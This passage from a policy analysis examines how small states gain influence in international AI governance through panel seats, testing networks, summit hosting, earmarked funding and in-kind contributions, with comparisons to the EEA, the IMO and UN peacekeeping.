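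A country can still benefit from having a national on the panel, who knows the evidence well enough to explain it to officials at home and may notice gaps that others miss. The November brief recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Vukosi Marivate, a panel member from the University of Pretoria, said models do much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, as Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reported. A panel from fewer countries might have given language less space, though there is no way to check.

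The International AI Safety Report gives governments a more direct role in choosing people. Britain commissioned it after the Bletchley summit, and Bengio also chairs it. Its advisory panel covers 30 countries and includes nominees from the states that Britain invited to Bletchley, along with representatives of the EU, the OECD and the UN, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). Britain's 2023 guest list was still affecting who sat on the panel two years later. A government can be fairly sure of getting the person it wants onto the panel, but that person only advises Bengio, while members of the UN panel write their own report.

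### Invitation to the testing network

The network of testing institutes also grew out of a summit. In Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which announced a plan for a network "among key partners". The signatories praised governments for creating public or government-backed institutes and set no minimum staff or budget for joining the network.

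Singapore already had a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, with S$50 million in public money for research on trustworthy technology, according to *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* by IMDA, the government's media and communications authority. On 22 May, the second day of the summit, IMDA made the centre Singapore's AI safety institute, as NTU Singapore announced in *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). Designating an existing centre is much faster than building a new institute, but only a government that has already funded such a centre can do it.

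Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement, but it was a founding member of the network when it first met in San Francisco that November. Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology, represented Kenya, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. The launch statement, which Kenya Daily Monitor's *Kenya Leads Africa's Participation in The International AI Safety Network Launch* (2024) repeated, described the members as AI safety institutes "and government mandated offices". The second phrase allowed for a country with an envoy but no institute. Kenya's national AI centre opened only in December 2025, at the university JKUAT. The International Science Council (2026) found that most of the money for AI research in Kenya still comes from foreign grants and multinational companies.

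Kenya had a diplomat whom other governments knew, Thigo, who had served on the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. According to The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*, Kenya deliberately works through multilateral forums because small countries have more influence there than in dealings with a single great power. Kenya was also the network's only African member, which gave the others a reason to include it. How much each of these factors mattered is unclear.

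Australia also became a founding member before it had its own institute. More than a year after the launch, ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* still described the Australian institute as newly created.

When the network was founded, a government could join on the basis of its intentions, but that may no longer be possible. The network had the same ten members in July 2026 as in November 2024, and Germany and Italy still had no places of their own, despite signing in Seoul. A state that wants to join a body like this should approach the founders while they are still deciding whom to admit.

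### Hosting a summit

The host of a summit decides who comes and who speaks. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said that inviting China to Bletchley "wasn't an easy decision" and that many people had criticised him for it, Virgin Radio Dubai reported. The leaders of South Korea and Britain chaired the leaders' session in Seoul, and the two countries planned to ask only "a limited number of participants" to report on their progress, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

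Hosts have the most freedom over texts they issue in their own name. At Bletchley the participating countries agreed a joint declaration, but Britain also published its own *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). A host can include statements in such a document that not every guest would accept, but they commit only the host. Guests can also refuse to sign a joint text, as the United States and Britain did with the declaration at France's summit in Paris in February 2025.

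India used its turn as host in February 2026 to change the emphasis from that of Britain's "AI Safety Summit", holding an "AI Impact Summit" organised around people, planet and progress. It was the first summit in the series held in the global South (United Nations in India, 2026), and Guterres used his speech there to argue that a handful of countries could not decide AI's future. Kratsios used the same summit to reject global governance of AI, so hosting also gives a platform to guests who disagree with the host. India is a poor guide for small countries because other governments would listen to it without a summit.

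Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, is a better test. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, and Guterres co-chaired the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026, a date that Nationnews' *Barbados to host international AI safety summit* (2026) had reported about three weeks earlier. The UN panel, which has no Barbadian member, held its second meeting alongside the summit, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026).

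The organisers of the Bridgetown AI summit left military AI off the programme and gave one of two roundtables to access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reported that they planned no negotiated outcome. They could therefore issue a closing call without anyone else's consent. The list of expected participants included ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. Barbados could hardly have gathered them without the UN as co-host.

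Mottley told the summit that small states often get no chance to give their view on the rules they have to live with, allAfrica reported. She wanted a buyer of an AI service to be able to cut it off in an emergency, and she agreed that a developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados. It is unclear whether she changed the outcome. Guterres had proposed the framework for managing AI risks before the summit, and his summary of it, as allAfrica reported it, includes neither of her demands. It does include help for every country to apply the safety measures, which suits Barbados, but the UN was already asking for that.

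The call itself may not lead to much. According to Berliner Zeitung, the hosts' statement contained no firm funding pledges, and there was no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) quotes Guterres asking governments to "develop within the next year" a framework, but at his closing press conference he described the call as one to "begin discussions". He leaves office at the end of December, so Barbados will need another sponsor at the UN for the call to progress.

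Invited states can also gain from a summit. Finland's transport minister, Lulu Ranne, said that the Barbados meeting had heeded a call by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister to control frontier AI models, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. She was praising her own government's initiative, but 32 states and the European Commission had signed it by then. The Commission's signature was especially useful to Norway because Norway has no vote on EU law.

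### Paying without a vote: the European Economic Area

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are not EU members, but they take part in its single market through the European Economic Area (EEA), under an agreement in force since 1994. In return they adopt the EU's rules for that market, though they have no votes in the Council and no members in the European Parliament.

They also contribute to the EU programmes they join, such as research funding, in proportion to the size of their economies. Separately, they agreed to provide about €3.3 billion for 2021 to 2028 to reduce inequalities in the EU's poorer members, with nearly all of it coming from Norway. The programme payments let Norwegian researchers compete for EU grants on much the same terms as Finnish ones, but they don't give the contributing countries a vote on the programmes' budgets or on the law.

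The three states have the best chance of influencing a law while the Commission is still drafting it. The EEA Agreement requires the Commission to consult their experts informally, as it consults those of member states. Once the EU has adopted the law, a joint committee adds it to the agreement, and each of the three can in principle refuse. But the EU may then suspend the related part of the agreement, and none of the three has ever gone through with a refusal. In 2011 Norway's government announced that it would block a directive opening postal services to more competition, but a new government dropped the objection in 2013.

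The European AI Board, which advises on how to apply the EU's AI Act, has one representative for each EU member state. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which are in the EEA but not the EU, therefore have no vote on it, even though the Act is meant to apply to them too.

Whether this is a bad arrangement for the three depends on their alternative. If Norway left the EEA, a Norwegian company selling AI systems in Germany would still have to follow EU rules, but Norway's government would lose its right to be consulted. A smaller state that considers paying to take part in another body should ask for a similar right in writing. Cameroon and Ghana became observers at the Council of Europe's AI committee after the treaty was final, too late to be consulted on the text.

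### Seats without staff

Guterres said in Barbados that 111 of the countries at the first UN Dialogue in July 2026 had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. That is about two-thirds of the 163 delegations present. Many of these governments are also short of technical experts to advise their delegates. According to World Bank figures that the UN's technology envoy cited before the Barbados summit, high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

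Absence is the most visible sign of a shortage, but it can mislead. In the February vote on the scientific panel, 72 of the UN's 193 members neither voted nor abstained. But about 180 took part in the November vote on the Russian draft, so most of the 72 could evidently send someone when they thought it mattered. Unpaid dues may also explain some absences, because a state that owes two full years of contributions normally loses its vote in the Assembly. On the day of the panel vote, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to get back under that limit.

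Silence is harder to detect, since a delegate who never speaks still appears on the attendance list. Written work is a better sign of participation than attendance. AISI's account of the July meeting in Seoul lists papers by three members' institutes, but none by Kenya's or Australia's. Those two may have helped in other ways, but a member that never drafts anything is mostly reacting to what others have written.

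Governments usually comment late because they weren't following the drafts. In the negotiations on the UN panel, the limit on how many members could share a nationality entered the text in June, was gone by mid-July and was back in August. A diplomat who read the June draft and then turned to other work would have missed the removal and relied on another delegation to get the limit restored.

The panel meets mainly online, so its members save on travel but still need time for the reading. The founding resolution encourages donors to pay the fares of participants from developing countries who attend the Dialogue. The New York session in May 2027 will last about two days, but the co-chairs also have to consult governments on the "common understandings" that the second Dialogue is meant to produce. A government that wants to influence them will need someone to follow those talks from the first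 draft.

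## Paying with money: what assessed, voluntary and earmarked contributions buy

A government that cannot spare an official to follow a negotiation from the first draft may still have money to give. The AI bodies need it. Zambia abstained on the Russian resolution because the second Dialogue lacked funds. What a donor gets for its money depends mostly on who decides how to spend it.

### Compulsory dues

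Under the UN's formula, the smallest members owe roughly $35,000 a year towards the regular budget and the United States owes more than $700 million, but each country has one vote in the General Assembly.

Paying a lot doesn't get a state a better seat either. In 2000 Japan was assessed about a fifth of the UN's regular budget, more than Britain, China, France and Russia combined, but unlike them it had no permanent seat on the Security Council. In 2005 it campaigned with Brazil, Germany and India for new permanent seats, but the General Assembly never voted on their draft resolution. Any change would have needed ratification by all five permanent members, and China opposed Japan's bid.

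The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, and the World Bank both link votes to payments. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (Druschke and Nievas, 2026) assembles data on who pays, who votes and who receives the money in more than 60 international organisations from 1920 to 2024. It finds that, relative to the size of their economies, the poorest fifth of countries pay about 26 times as much as the richest fifth for 1 percent of the votes at the IMF.

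Every IMF member pays about the same price for a vote, so a vote takes a larger share of a smaller economy's output. If 1 percent of the votes cost $5 billion, a country with an economy of $2 trillion would pay 0.25 percent of a year's output for them, and a country with an economy of $50 billion would pay 10 percent. High-income countries hold about 70 percent of the IMF's votes, and the G7 alone holds about 41 percent.

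Druschke and Nievas counted a developing country as aligned with the G7 if it was in the top quarter for cooperation agreements with G7 members over the previous five years. Aligned countries have 52 percent of the developing world's people and 48 percent of its output, but they received about 70 percent of the money from the World Bank's main lending arm. At the UN, about 20 percent of the money went to countries aligned with the Security Council's permanent members, a share much closer to those countries' weight in the world.

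The comparison is suggestive but a little loose, because the permanent members include China and Russia but not Germany or Japan. A government might also sign agreements with the G7 because it hopes for a loan. Druschke and Nievas checked for this partly by using changes of government after elections. The link held up, but they describe it as a systematic pattern without claiming it is strictly causal.

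Buying votes at a fixed price therefore suits large economies. A smaller state pays least for a vote in bodies that set contributions by capacity to pay, though, as with the Russian draft, that vote seldom decides the outcome.

### Earmarking as a substitute for votes

Voluntary payments have grown far larger than dues in most of the UN. According to Erin Graham's *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations* (2024), donors earmarked 61 percent of the UN's $60 billion budget in 2021, and nearly 80 percent of the money that went through its development agencies. UN governing bodies, where poor and rich states often have equal votes, have no direct control over earmarked money.

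Wealthy states may prefer loose rules on earmarking. In *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design* (2020), Graham and Serdaru argue that such rules serve these states as a substitute for weighted votes. Their evidence comes from international climate funds. Where a fund belonged to a development bank, members were used to the idea that those who pay more should have more say, and the fund weighted its votes. Inside the UN, where members expect equality, wealthy states sought permission to earmark instead.

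Climate funds are a good test of this because they share a subject but their host organisations have different customs. But there are only a handful of these funds, and wealthy governments helped decide where to put them. Some of those governments may have chosen a host because its customs gave them control.

Earmarking is also an imperfect substitute for a weighted vote, because a vote counts towards decisions on everybody's money, while an earmark covers only the donor's own. This can still suit a small donor well. Suppose a fund has $100 million and a small state gives $2 million of it. With 2 percent of the votes, the state may never decide a result, as Luxembourg never did under the 12-vote rule of 1958. If it earmarks the money instead, it decides how the fund spends $2 million.

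But large donors can earmark too. If they earmark $80 million of the remaining $98 million, the governing body has $18 million left to allocate. A member that gives nothing may have an equal vote on that body, but the vote then covers less than a fifth of the money.

The UN's early voluntary programmes prohibited earmarks. From the 1960s the organisation changed its rules because states such as the Netherlands and Sweden, both fairly small donors, were offering money for specific purposes. They wanted to add to the UN's work and did not plan to take decisions away from its governing bodies. About 40 years later, earmarked money had become the dominant kind, and donors were using it in place of unrestricted contributions. The African's *Why UN financing matters for effective multilateralism* (2024) reports that the United States, Germany and Japan supplied 38 percent of all voluntary funding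 to the UN system in 2022.

The Dutch and the Swedes influenced the UN in the strict sense, since it changed its rules to take their money. This is one of the clearest cases of smaller donors changing how an international organisation works, but much larger states eventually gained the most from it. A government that offers an AI body money on new terms should consider how the biggest donors would use the same terms.

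The change has been hard to reverse. In 2018 member states adopted a Funding Compact, under which donors would give more core money (unrestricted funds for an organisation's general work) and UN agencies would be more open and efficient. Graham finds that the core share of voluntary funding has fallen since. *The Perfect UN Financing Storm* (Hendra 2025) reports that by 2023 core money made up only 18.8 percent of contributions to the UN development system.

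### How much an earmark changes

An earmark doesn't always change what the recipient does, because the recipient can move its own money to other work. In the earlier example, the effect of Norway's $1 million for training AI regulators in Pacific island states depends on how much the agency would have spent on that training anyway.

| Agency's own plan for the training | Spending on the training after the gift | Increase due to Norway |
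|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | None |
| $200,000 | $1 million | $800,000 |
| Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |

The table assumes that the agency shifts all its own money to other work once Norway pays. In the first row, Norway has in effect made an unrestricted gift, although its minister can still announce a training programme. A donor has to see the agency's budget before it signs to know which row applies.

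An agency with little core money has less to move around, so earmarks probably direct the UN's work more firmly now than when core money was plentiful. Contributions to the UN development system fell by 16 percent, almost $9 billion, between 2022 and 2023, according to Hendra. The Global Observatory's *Beyond Trump* (2026) argues that shrinking budgets put organisations under more pressure to please their remaining donors. It examines how far-right governments use voluntary funding to change organisations in ways most members would not vote for, and notes that some mainstream governments also increasingly earmark money for curbing migration.

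A small state can use this opening too, for aims that other members like better or worse.

### What earmarking costs the organisation

Each donor of earmarked money wants its own reports, which leaves staff less time for the work itself. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, tested whether this affects project results. They studied 7,571 projects that the World Bank and four smaller development institutions approved between 1990 and 2020, and counted a project as earmarked if restricted donor money paid for any part of it.

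Evaluators rate the World Bank's own work on each project from 1 to 6. After adjusting for country, sector, year and size, Heinzel and colleagues found that earmarked projects scored only about 0.07 points lower than others. Donors might earmark money for projects they favor that would have scored badly anyway, so the researchers also used differences in how often donors earmark each type of loan. This method gave a gap of about 0.47 points, but it is valid only if, after the adjustments, loan type affects scores solely through earmarking.

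A more useful finding for a donor is that, across roughly 3,100 World Bank projects, staff spent around 1.5 times as much each year on supervising an earmarked project as on a comparable one funded from core money.

The pattern is uneven outside the World Bank. The African Development Bank's earmarked projects scored clearly lower. The Asian and Caribbean banks showed no reliable difference, though the Caribbean sample had only 14 projects. At the International Fund for Agricultural Development, earmarked projects did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The drop in scores appeared in ratings of the institutions' own performance, but not in ratings of whether projects achieved their aims.

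Evidence on whole organisations supports the same conclusion. In *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?*, Reinsberg and Siauwijaya found lower performance ratings at organisations that rely more on earmarked money. Weak organisations might simply attract more earmarked money, but this is less likely because donors tend to give more of it after a good evaluation.

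Influence over a badly run AI body is worth little to a state. The effects on quality are small enough for most donors to accept. The cost of supervision matters more, particularly for small grants.

### Staff and attention

A donor's best allies may be the organisation's own staff. In an experiment, Heinzel, Reinsberg and Siauwijaya showed staff of six UN organisations randomly varied descriptions of earmarked funding and asked for their opinions. Staff clearly preferred money earmarked for their own area of work, according to PoliSciData's *UN Staff Prefer Earmarked Funds for Their Own Work*. The type of earmark made no difference to how much funding staff thought their organisation should have, or to the overheads they expected it to charge.

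So an official who runs a small programme on testing AI in African languages will probably welcome a grant for it, and may defend the programme when the organisation next makes cuts. But the experiment measured only what staff said they preferred, which doesn't show that they would change a recommendation to please the donor.

Having nationals on an organisation's staff may partly replace earmarking. Thorvaldsdottir, in *Earmarking, staffing and control of international organizations*, matched data on rich countries' earmarked contributions with data on the staff of UN agencies. Donors with more of their nationals on the staff attached fewer restrictions to their money. She expected this because she reasoned that a government with other ways to influence an organisation has less need to control each dollar.

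The pattern also held for staff who don't work on policy, which makes her reasoning look weaker. A government that gets on well with an organisation might both see more of its citizens hired there and trust it with unrestricted money, without either causing the other.

Holding an agency's top post seems to increase both a country's funding for the agency and its staff there. Between 1996 and 2022, 25 UN agencies received more voluntary money from countries whose nationals held their top posts. Those countries' professional staff also grew about 4 percent a year faster than expected, or about four extra people a year for a country with 100. After 2010 the staff gain held up for developing countries but faded for rich ones. Some of the link with funding may run the other way, because governments sometimes promise funds to get a candidate elected. *Informal state influence in international organizations*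 (2025) examines whether donors earmark differently when one of their nationals heads the organisation.

States can contribute without being full members. *Porous organizational boundaries and associated states* (Hofmann et al., 2023) sorts associated states into "payrollers", "sponsors" and "advisors", according to whether and how they provide money or ideas, and treats these roles as channels of influence. Norway's relationship with the EU has elements of all three.

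All of these channels help donors shape separate parts of an organisation. *Siloes of influence* (Reinsberg and Heinzel 2026), the introduction to a journal issue on how states resource international organisations, warns that earmarked funds and sponsored posts fragment these bodies and often make them less efficient. An AI body with 30 staff could end up as five small national projects that share an office, and its members would have trouble agreeing on anything.

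### Binding rules: the shipping test

The studies so far measure spending, staffing and performance. A state that wants a rule on frontier AI needs large states to accept a text, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, is a better test of whether contributions help with this. The IMO writes rules that bind shipowners almost everywhere, each member has one vote, and small states pay a large part of the dues.

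A member's dues at the International Maritime Organization depend mainly on the tonnage of the ships that fly its flag, with a smaller part based on its capacity to pay. Shipowners can register a ship almost anywhere, and many choose countries with low taxes and convenient rules. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands therefore have the largest registered fleets, and in recent years they have together paid around a third of the dues, compared with a few percent for the United States.

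When the organisation's Assembly first elected its Maritime Safety Committee in 1959, it left out Liberia and Panama. The founding treaty reserved at least eight of the fourteen seats for "the largest ship-owning nations", and by registered tonnage Liberia ranked third in the world and Panama eighth. Their opponents argued that foreigners really owned the ships. In 1960 the International Court of Justice advised, by nine votes to five, in favour of Liberia and Panama, because the treaty's wording made registered tonnage the test.

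The Marshall Islands is a more recent test, because it wanted a rule that many larger states did not. In May 2015 its foreign minister, Tony de Brum, went to London to ask the IMO's environment committee for a target to cut shipping's greenhouse gas emissions. His country had some tens of thousands of people and the world's third-largest ship registry. The committee put the matter off, and three years later adopted a first strategy that aimed to at least halve emissions by 2050.

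In 2021 the Marshall Islands and Solomon Islands proposed that the International Maritime Organization charge ships $100 for every tonne of emissions. In April 2025 members approved, by 63 votes to 16, a weaker scheme that would charge ships only for emissions above set limits. Pacific island states abstained because they thought it did too little. When members met that October to adopt the scheme, the United States threatened the scheme's supporters with visa restrictions and extra port fees, among other penalties. Members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

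The Marshall Islands probably had some influence. A price on emissions seemed unlikely in 2015, but ten years later most members that voted yes or no backed a scheme that included one. It is hard to attribute that influence to its dues, however. Solomon Islands, which has hardly any ships and pays very little, signed the same proposal, and the EU had its own reasons for wanting a price. In the final vote, a member that pays a few percent of the dues did more to change the result through threats over visas and ports than the Marshall Islands could with its much larger payment.

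Evidence from the IMO also needs care because many of its treaties take effect only when states with a certain share of the world's tonnage have joined. The convention on ship recycling, which governments adopted in 2009, needed at least 15 states with 40 percent of world tonnage, as well as enough recycling capacity. Liberia and Bangladesh met the remaining requirements when they joined in June 2023, Liberia with its fleet and Bangladesh with its shipbreaking yards, and the treaty took effect two years later. Liberia's leverage came from its tonnage, so it would have had the same leverage if every member had paid equal dues.

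It is also unclear whose preferences a flag state represents. Private companies based in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshall Islands registries, and the money for the dues ultimately comes from shipowners, who can move their ships to another flag if they dislike a government's policy.

Smaller states are unlikely to end up in a comparable position in AI. If members of an AI body paid according to the computing power on their territory, the United States would owe about three-quarters of the budget and China most of the rest.

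### Who pays for the UN's scientific panel

The UN panel's first report, published in July 2026, names its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology industry. It does not disclose how much each gave, whether in money or in kind, or on what conditions. Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden made this one of their main complaints in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They add that the report contains no declarations of interests by individual members, although the panel's founding rules require members to disclose theirs.

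Tucker and colleagues worry that outsiders cannot check whether donors have captured the panel, though they say none of this is evidence that it has happened. They also find it awkward that a panel which warns about the concentration of AI power depends on three rich governments and a fund with roots in the technology industry.

Germany has two members on the panel, but this is not clear evidence of donor influence, because the United States and China also have two each and the report does not name them as funders. The report also gives more attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems, which might suit rich donors better than poorer member states. Tucker and colleagues suggest instead that this emphasis reflects the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. Either explanation could be right, and the published information is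 not enough to choose between them.

Evidence from elsewhere in the UN suggests that donor money mostly changes which activities go ahead. A funder might get an extra workshop on a subject it cares about, or a thematic brief sooner. Changing a finding would be harder, because forty unpaid experts from 37 countries would have to agree to it, and many of them have reputations to protect.

Some of the gaps are excusable because the panel produced the report within five months of the Assembly's vote on its members, but publishing four amounts would not have taken long.

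Tucker and colleagues compare how three organisations handle experts' declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency puts them in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a standing committee reviews the declarations in confidence. For the UN panel, they favour a public database like the European Medicines Agency's, and a committee that can require members to step aside. They also want donors to pay into a pooled or ring-fenced fund, so that no government's payment can be linked to a particular piece of work.

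The IPCC is already funded in a similar way. Governments make voluntary contributions to a trust fund, which covers meetings and the travel of experts from developing countries. The secretariat reports to governments what each has paid. The scientists who write the assessments are unpaid. In 2017, when the Trump administration moved to end American contributions, President Emmanuel Macron of France promised that Europe would cover the shortfall. The IPCC completed its sixth assessment by 2023.

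Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, so even a government that pays nothing into the IPCC's fund can object to a sentence. Tucker and colleagues call this approval the IPCC's sharpest independence problem, ahead of its funding. The UN panel's findings need no government's approval. This gives states fewer official ways to influence the findings and makes money relatively more important, so there is more reason to publish the amounts contributed than at the IPCC.

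A smaller donor could make this a condition of its own gift. Ireland, for example, could offer the panel unrestricted money for three years provided that the UN published every donor's contribution and terms. Most member states could support that condition, and Ireland would lose nothing by disclosure, since its own payment would be small and respectable.

### When a small payment is large enough

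A contribution of $1 million is about 0.002 percent of what the UN as a whole spends in a year, too little for anyone to reorganise work to get it. The same sum could cover a quarter of the budget of a body that costs $4 million a year. Small states that give money usually get more attention in small bodies, and most bodies that deal only with AI are small.

A donor's influence depends more on its share of the funding for a particular activity than on its share of the whole budget. A state that pays 3 percent of a body's costs might pay for all of its translation into Arabic and Portuguese. If it stopped, the translation would stop, at least until somebody else paid.

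Money is the easiest contribution to replace, because a dollar from Estonia buys the same things as a dollar from Canada. In Nash's model of bargaining, a recipient that can get the money elsewhere has a better outside option, so the donor can ask for less. Macron's promise that Europe would replace US funding for the IPCC showed that even the largest donor's money had substitutes. A donor has more leverage when others are cutting, when a deadline is close, or when it has promised several years of steady funding. UN agencies have complained for two decades that earmarked money is unpredictable, so a modest sum that arrives every January is worth more to them than its size suggests.

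Administrative costs limit how small a grant can usefully be. Suppose each separate grant needs $40,000 worth of reports and accounts. A grant of $100,000 then leaves $60,000 for the work, while a grant of $1 million leaves $960,000. Five small donors that each give $100,000 on separate terms would pay $200,000 in administration, but they might pay only $40,000 if they shared one agreement and one report.

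Pooled funds are the usual way to do this. Reinsberg's *Trust funds as a lever of influence at international development organizations* defines trust funds broadly, as vehicles that channel money for specific purposes through these organisations. Some serve one donor and others combine several. A donor to a shared fund gives up some control over its own money but gains a say over the other donors' money, particularly if contributors sit on the committee that runs the fund. Some funds reserve committee seats for donors that pay above a minimum. It is worth asking for that figure, because a payment just below it may buy only a mention in the annual report. Pooled funding in the UN development system is also getting scarcer. According to Hendra, it was $2.8 billion in 2023, 13 percent less than in 2022.

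A small donor can achieve more by paying for things that make an agreement easier to reach or carry out, such as travel, technical advice and shared tests, than by trying to buy a major power's consent. No plausible payment by a small state would persuade the United States or China to accept a binding rule on its AI developers. These governments don't need the money, and they could ignore a body that offered it.

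A donor could, for example, fund travel to the second UN Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. At $4,000 a trip, sending one delegate from each of the 111 countries that were new to AI talks at the first session would cost about $444,000. Most of these countries already have diplomats in New York, so the actual cost would be lower, and the donor could spend the difference on a week of technical briefings before the session. The donor could not tell the delegates what to say, but it would be paying for something Zambia has publicly asked for, and its own diplomats would meet officials from many other governments several days before the co-chairs began to write.

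## Contributing staff, testing, computing power and sites

An in-kind contribution can give a small state more leverage than its cost suggests, but only if the contribution is scarce, the state can withdraw it, and the other members trust the state. For example, a team of Kiswahili speakers who know how phone scams work in Nairobi is harder to replace than a cash grant.

Suppose the Kiswahili team costs Kenya $60,000 a year, and the other members of a testing network would need $300,000 and eight months to train one as good. How much Kenya can ask for depends on the $300,000 and the delay, not on the $60,000. As with the language laboratory, Kenya keeps that leverage only while it has future work to withhold. If the other members suspect that the team marks some countries' models harshly for political reasons, they will stop using its results, since few of them could check the work.

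### Troops and command posts in UN peacekeeping

UN peacekeeping has a much longer record of this kind of bargaining than AI does. *Only as fast as its troop contributors* (Oksamytna, Lundgren and Coleman, 2020) points out that the UN has no standing army, so it relies on its members for troops. Governments volunteer the soldiers, and the UN reimburses the governments at a flat monthly rate. Many of these governments also want their own nationals in charge.

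*Leadership Selection in United Nations Peacekeeping* (Oksamytna, Bove and Lundgren, 2021) examines more than 200 civilian and military leaders of 24 missions between 1990 and 2017. A country that sent troops to a mission was more likely to supply one of the mission's leaders. Military commanders tended to come from countries that had sent many troops for many years. The civilian heads, who usually outrank them, tended to come from states with institutional power at the UN.

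In the regressions in Oksamytna and colleagues' 2019 draft, each extra thousand troops a country contributed was associated with roughly three times the odds of supplying the mission's military commander. Any one country's chance was below 1 percent to begin with, so even a large contributor could not count on a particular post. The odds of supplying the civilian head roughly doubled, but that estimate was much less certain.

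The direction of causation is also a little unclear. The researchers counted each country's troops in a mission's second year, so if the UN appointed a commander in the first year, the count came after the appointment. A government might have sent more troops because its own general was in charge.

Individual cases suggest that governments bargain this way. In 2009 India threatened to send fewer troops unless it got more leadership posts. The next year an Indian general took command in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, although the host government objected. In Sierra Leone, Nigeria was the largest initial contributor, but the UN gave the command to an Indian, although India had sent 4,000 fewer troops than Nigeria. The Secretary-General replaced him after a bitter dispute within the mission. In Mali, Nigeria cut its contribution after its general did not get the command.

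Jean-Marie Guéhenno, who ran UN peacekeeping in the 2000s, disliked giving countries commands in return for troops because he thought it weakened commanders' loyalty to the UN, but he accepted the practice. A command is also of limited value to the country that receives it, because the commander carries out a mandate that the Security Council writes.

### Rwanda's threat over a UN report

In August 2010 someone leaked a draft UN report on crimes in the Congo between 1993 and 2003. The draft raised the possibility that Rwandan troops had committed genocide against Hutu refugees. Rwanda's foreign minister wrote to Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, that action on the report would "force us to withdraw" from commitments to the UN, especially peacekeeping, according to Nation's *Rwanda warns of Darfur troops pullout if UN publishes report*.

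Rwanda's threat to withdraw its peacekeepers carried weight. It supplied more than 3,200 of the nearly 22,000 peacekeepers in Darfur, in western Sudan, and a Rwandan general commanded the force, according to an AP story on Fox News, *UN chief in Rwanda to discuss threatened peacekeeper pullout*. UN News reported in *Ban’s discussions with Rwandan leader on UN rights report to continue* (2010) that Ban flew to Kigali, praised the Rwandan troops and encouraged the government to submit comments for release with the report. The UN also delayed publication by a month to give all the governments concerned time to comment.

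President Paul Kagame backed away from the threat on 24 September, according to Human Rights Watch (2010), and the UN published the report a week later. Human Rights Watch found no substantive difference between the leaked and final versions. DW's *Congo report* (2010) disagreed, because the final text had more words such as "allegedly" and "apparently". Both readings have some support. The draft described "systematic and widespread" attacks, and the final version calls them "apparent systematic and widespread attacks". But the UN kept the conclusion Rwanda most wanted removed, that a court might find some of the attacks to be genocide.

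Rwanda therefore got a visit, some softer wording and a delay, but not what it had asked for. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the troops, since other accused governments had protested too. Rwanda would also have lost its command and nearly $40 million a year by leaving Darfur, at the UN's rate at the time of about $1,000 per soldier per month. As Iliopoulos noted on the Crimes of War website, it had made a similar threat in 2008, after a Spanish judge indicted the mission's Rwandan deputy commander. Its troops were still in Darfur two years after that threat.

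The UN could give India a command with little harm to its other members, but suppressing a report on mass killings would have discredited the whole organisation. Similarly, a state that tests AI models for an international body can reasonably ask to lead the next round of tests, but it should not expect the other members to suppress a result it dislikes.

### Joint tests of AI models

The network of national testing institutes has published three joint exercises. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a freely downloadable model from the American company Meta. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 89.9 percent in Singapore's test and 96.4 percent in the American one, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

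The three teams shared their code and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's output and extracted its answers in different ways. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent. On a reading test, the American score was almost ten points above the British one, partly because the Americans had put more work into the instructions they gave the model. Governments that plan to rely on each other's results need to know that such differences in method can change the scores.

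In early 2025, Singapore led the second exercise, which covered ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime. Singapore ran the prompts through two downloadable models, and a third model judged whether the answers were acceptable. Each institute then had people check the judgements in its own languages. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, and the automated judge still needed human oversight.

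The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led testing on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026).

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, went through the published reports to work out who had done what.

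| Member | Exercises it led | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises in which it led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
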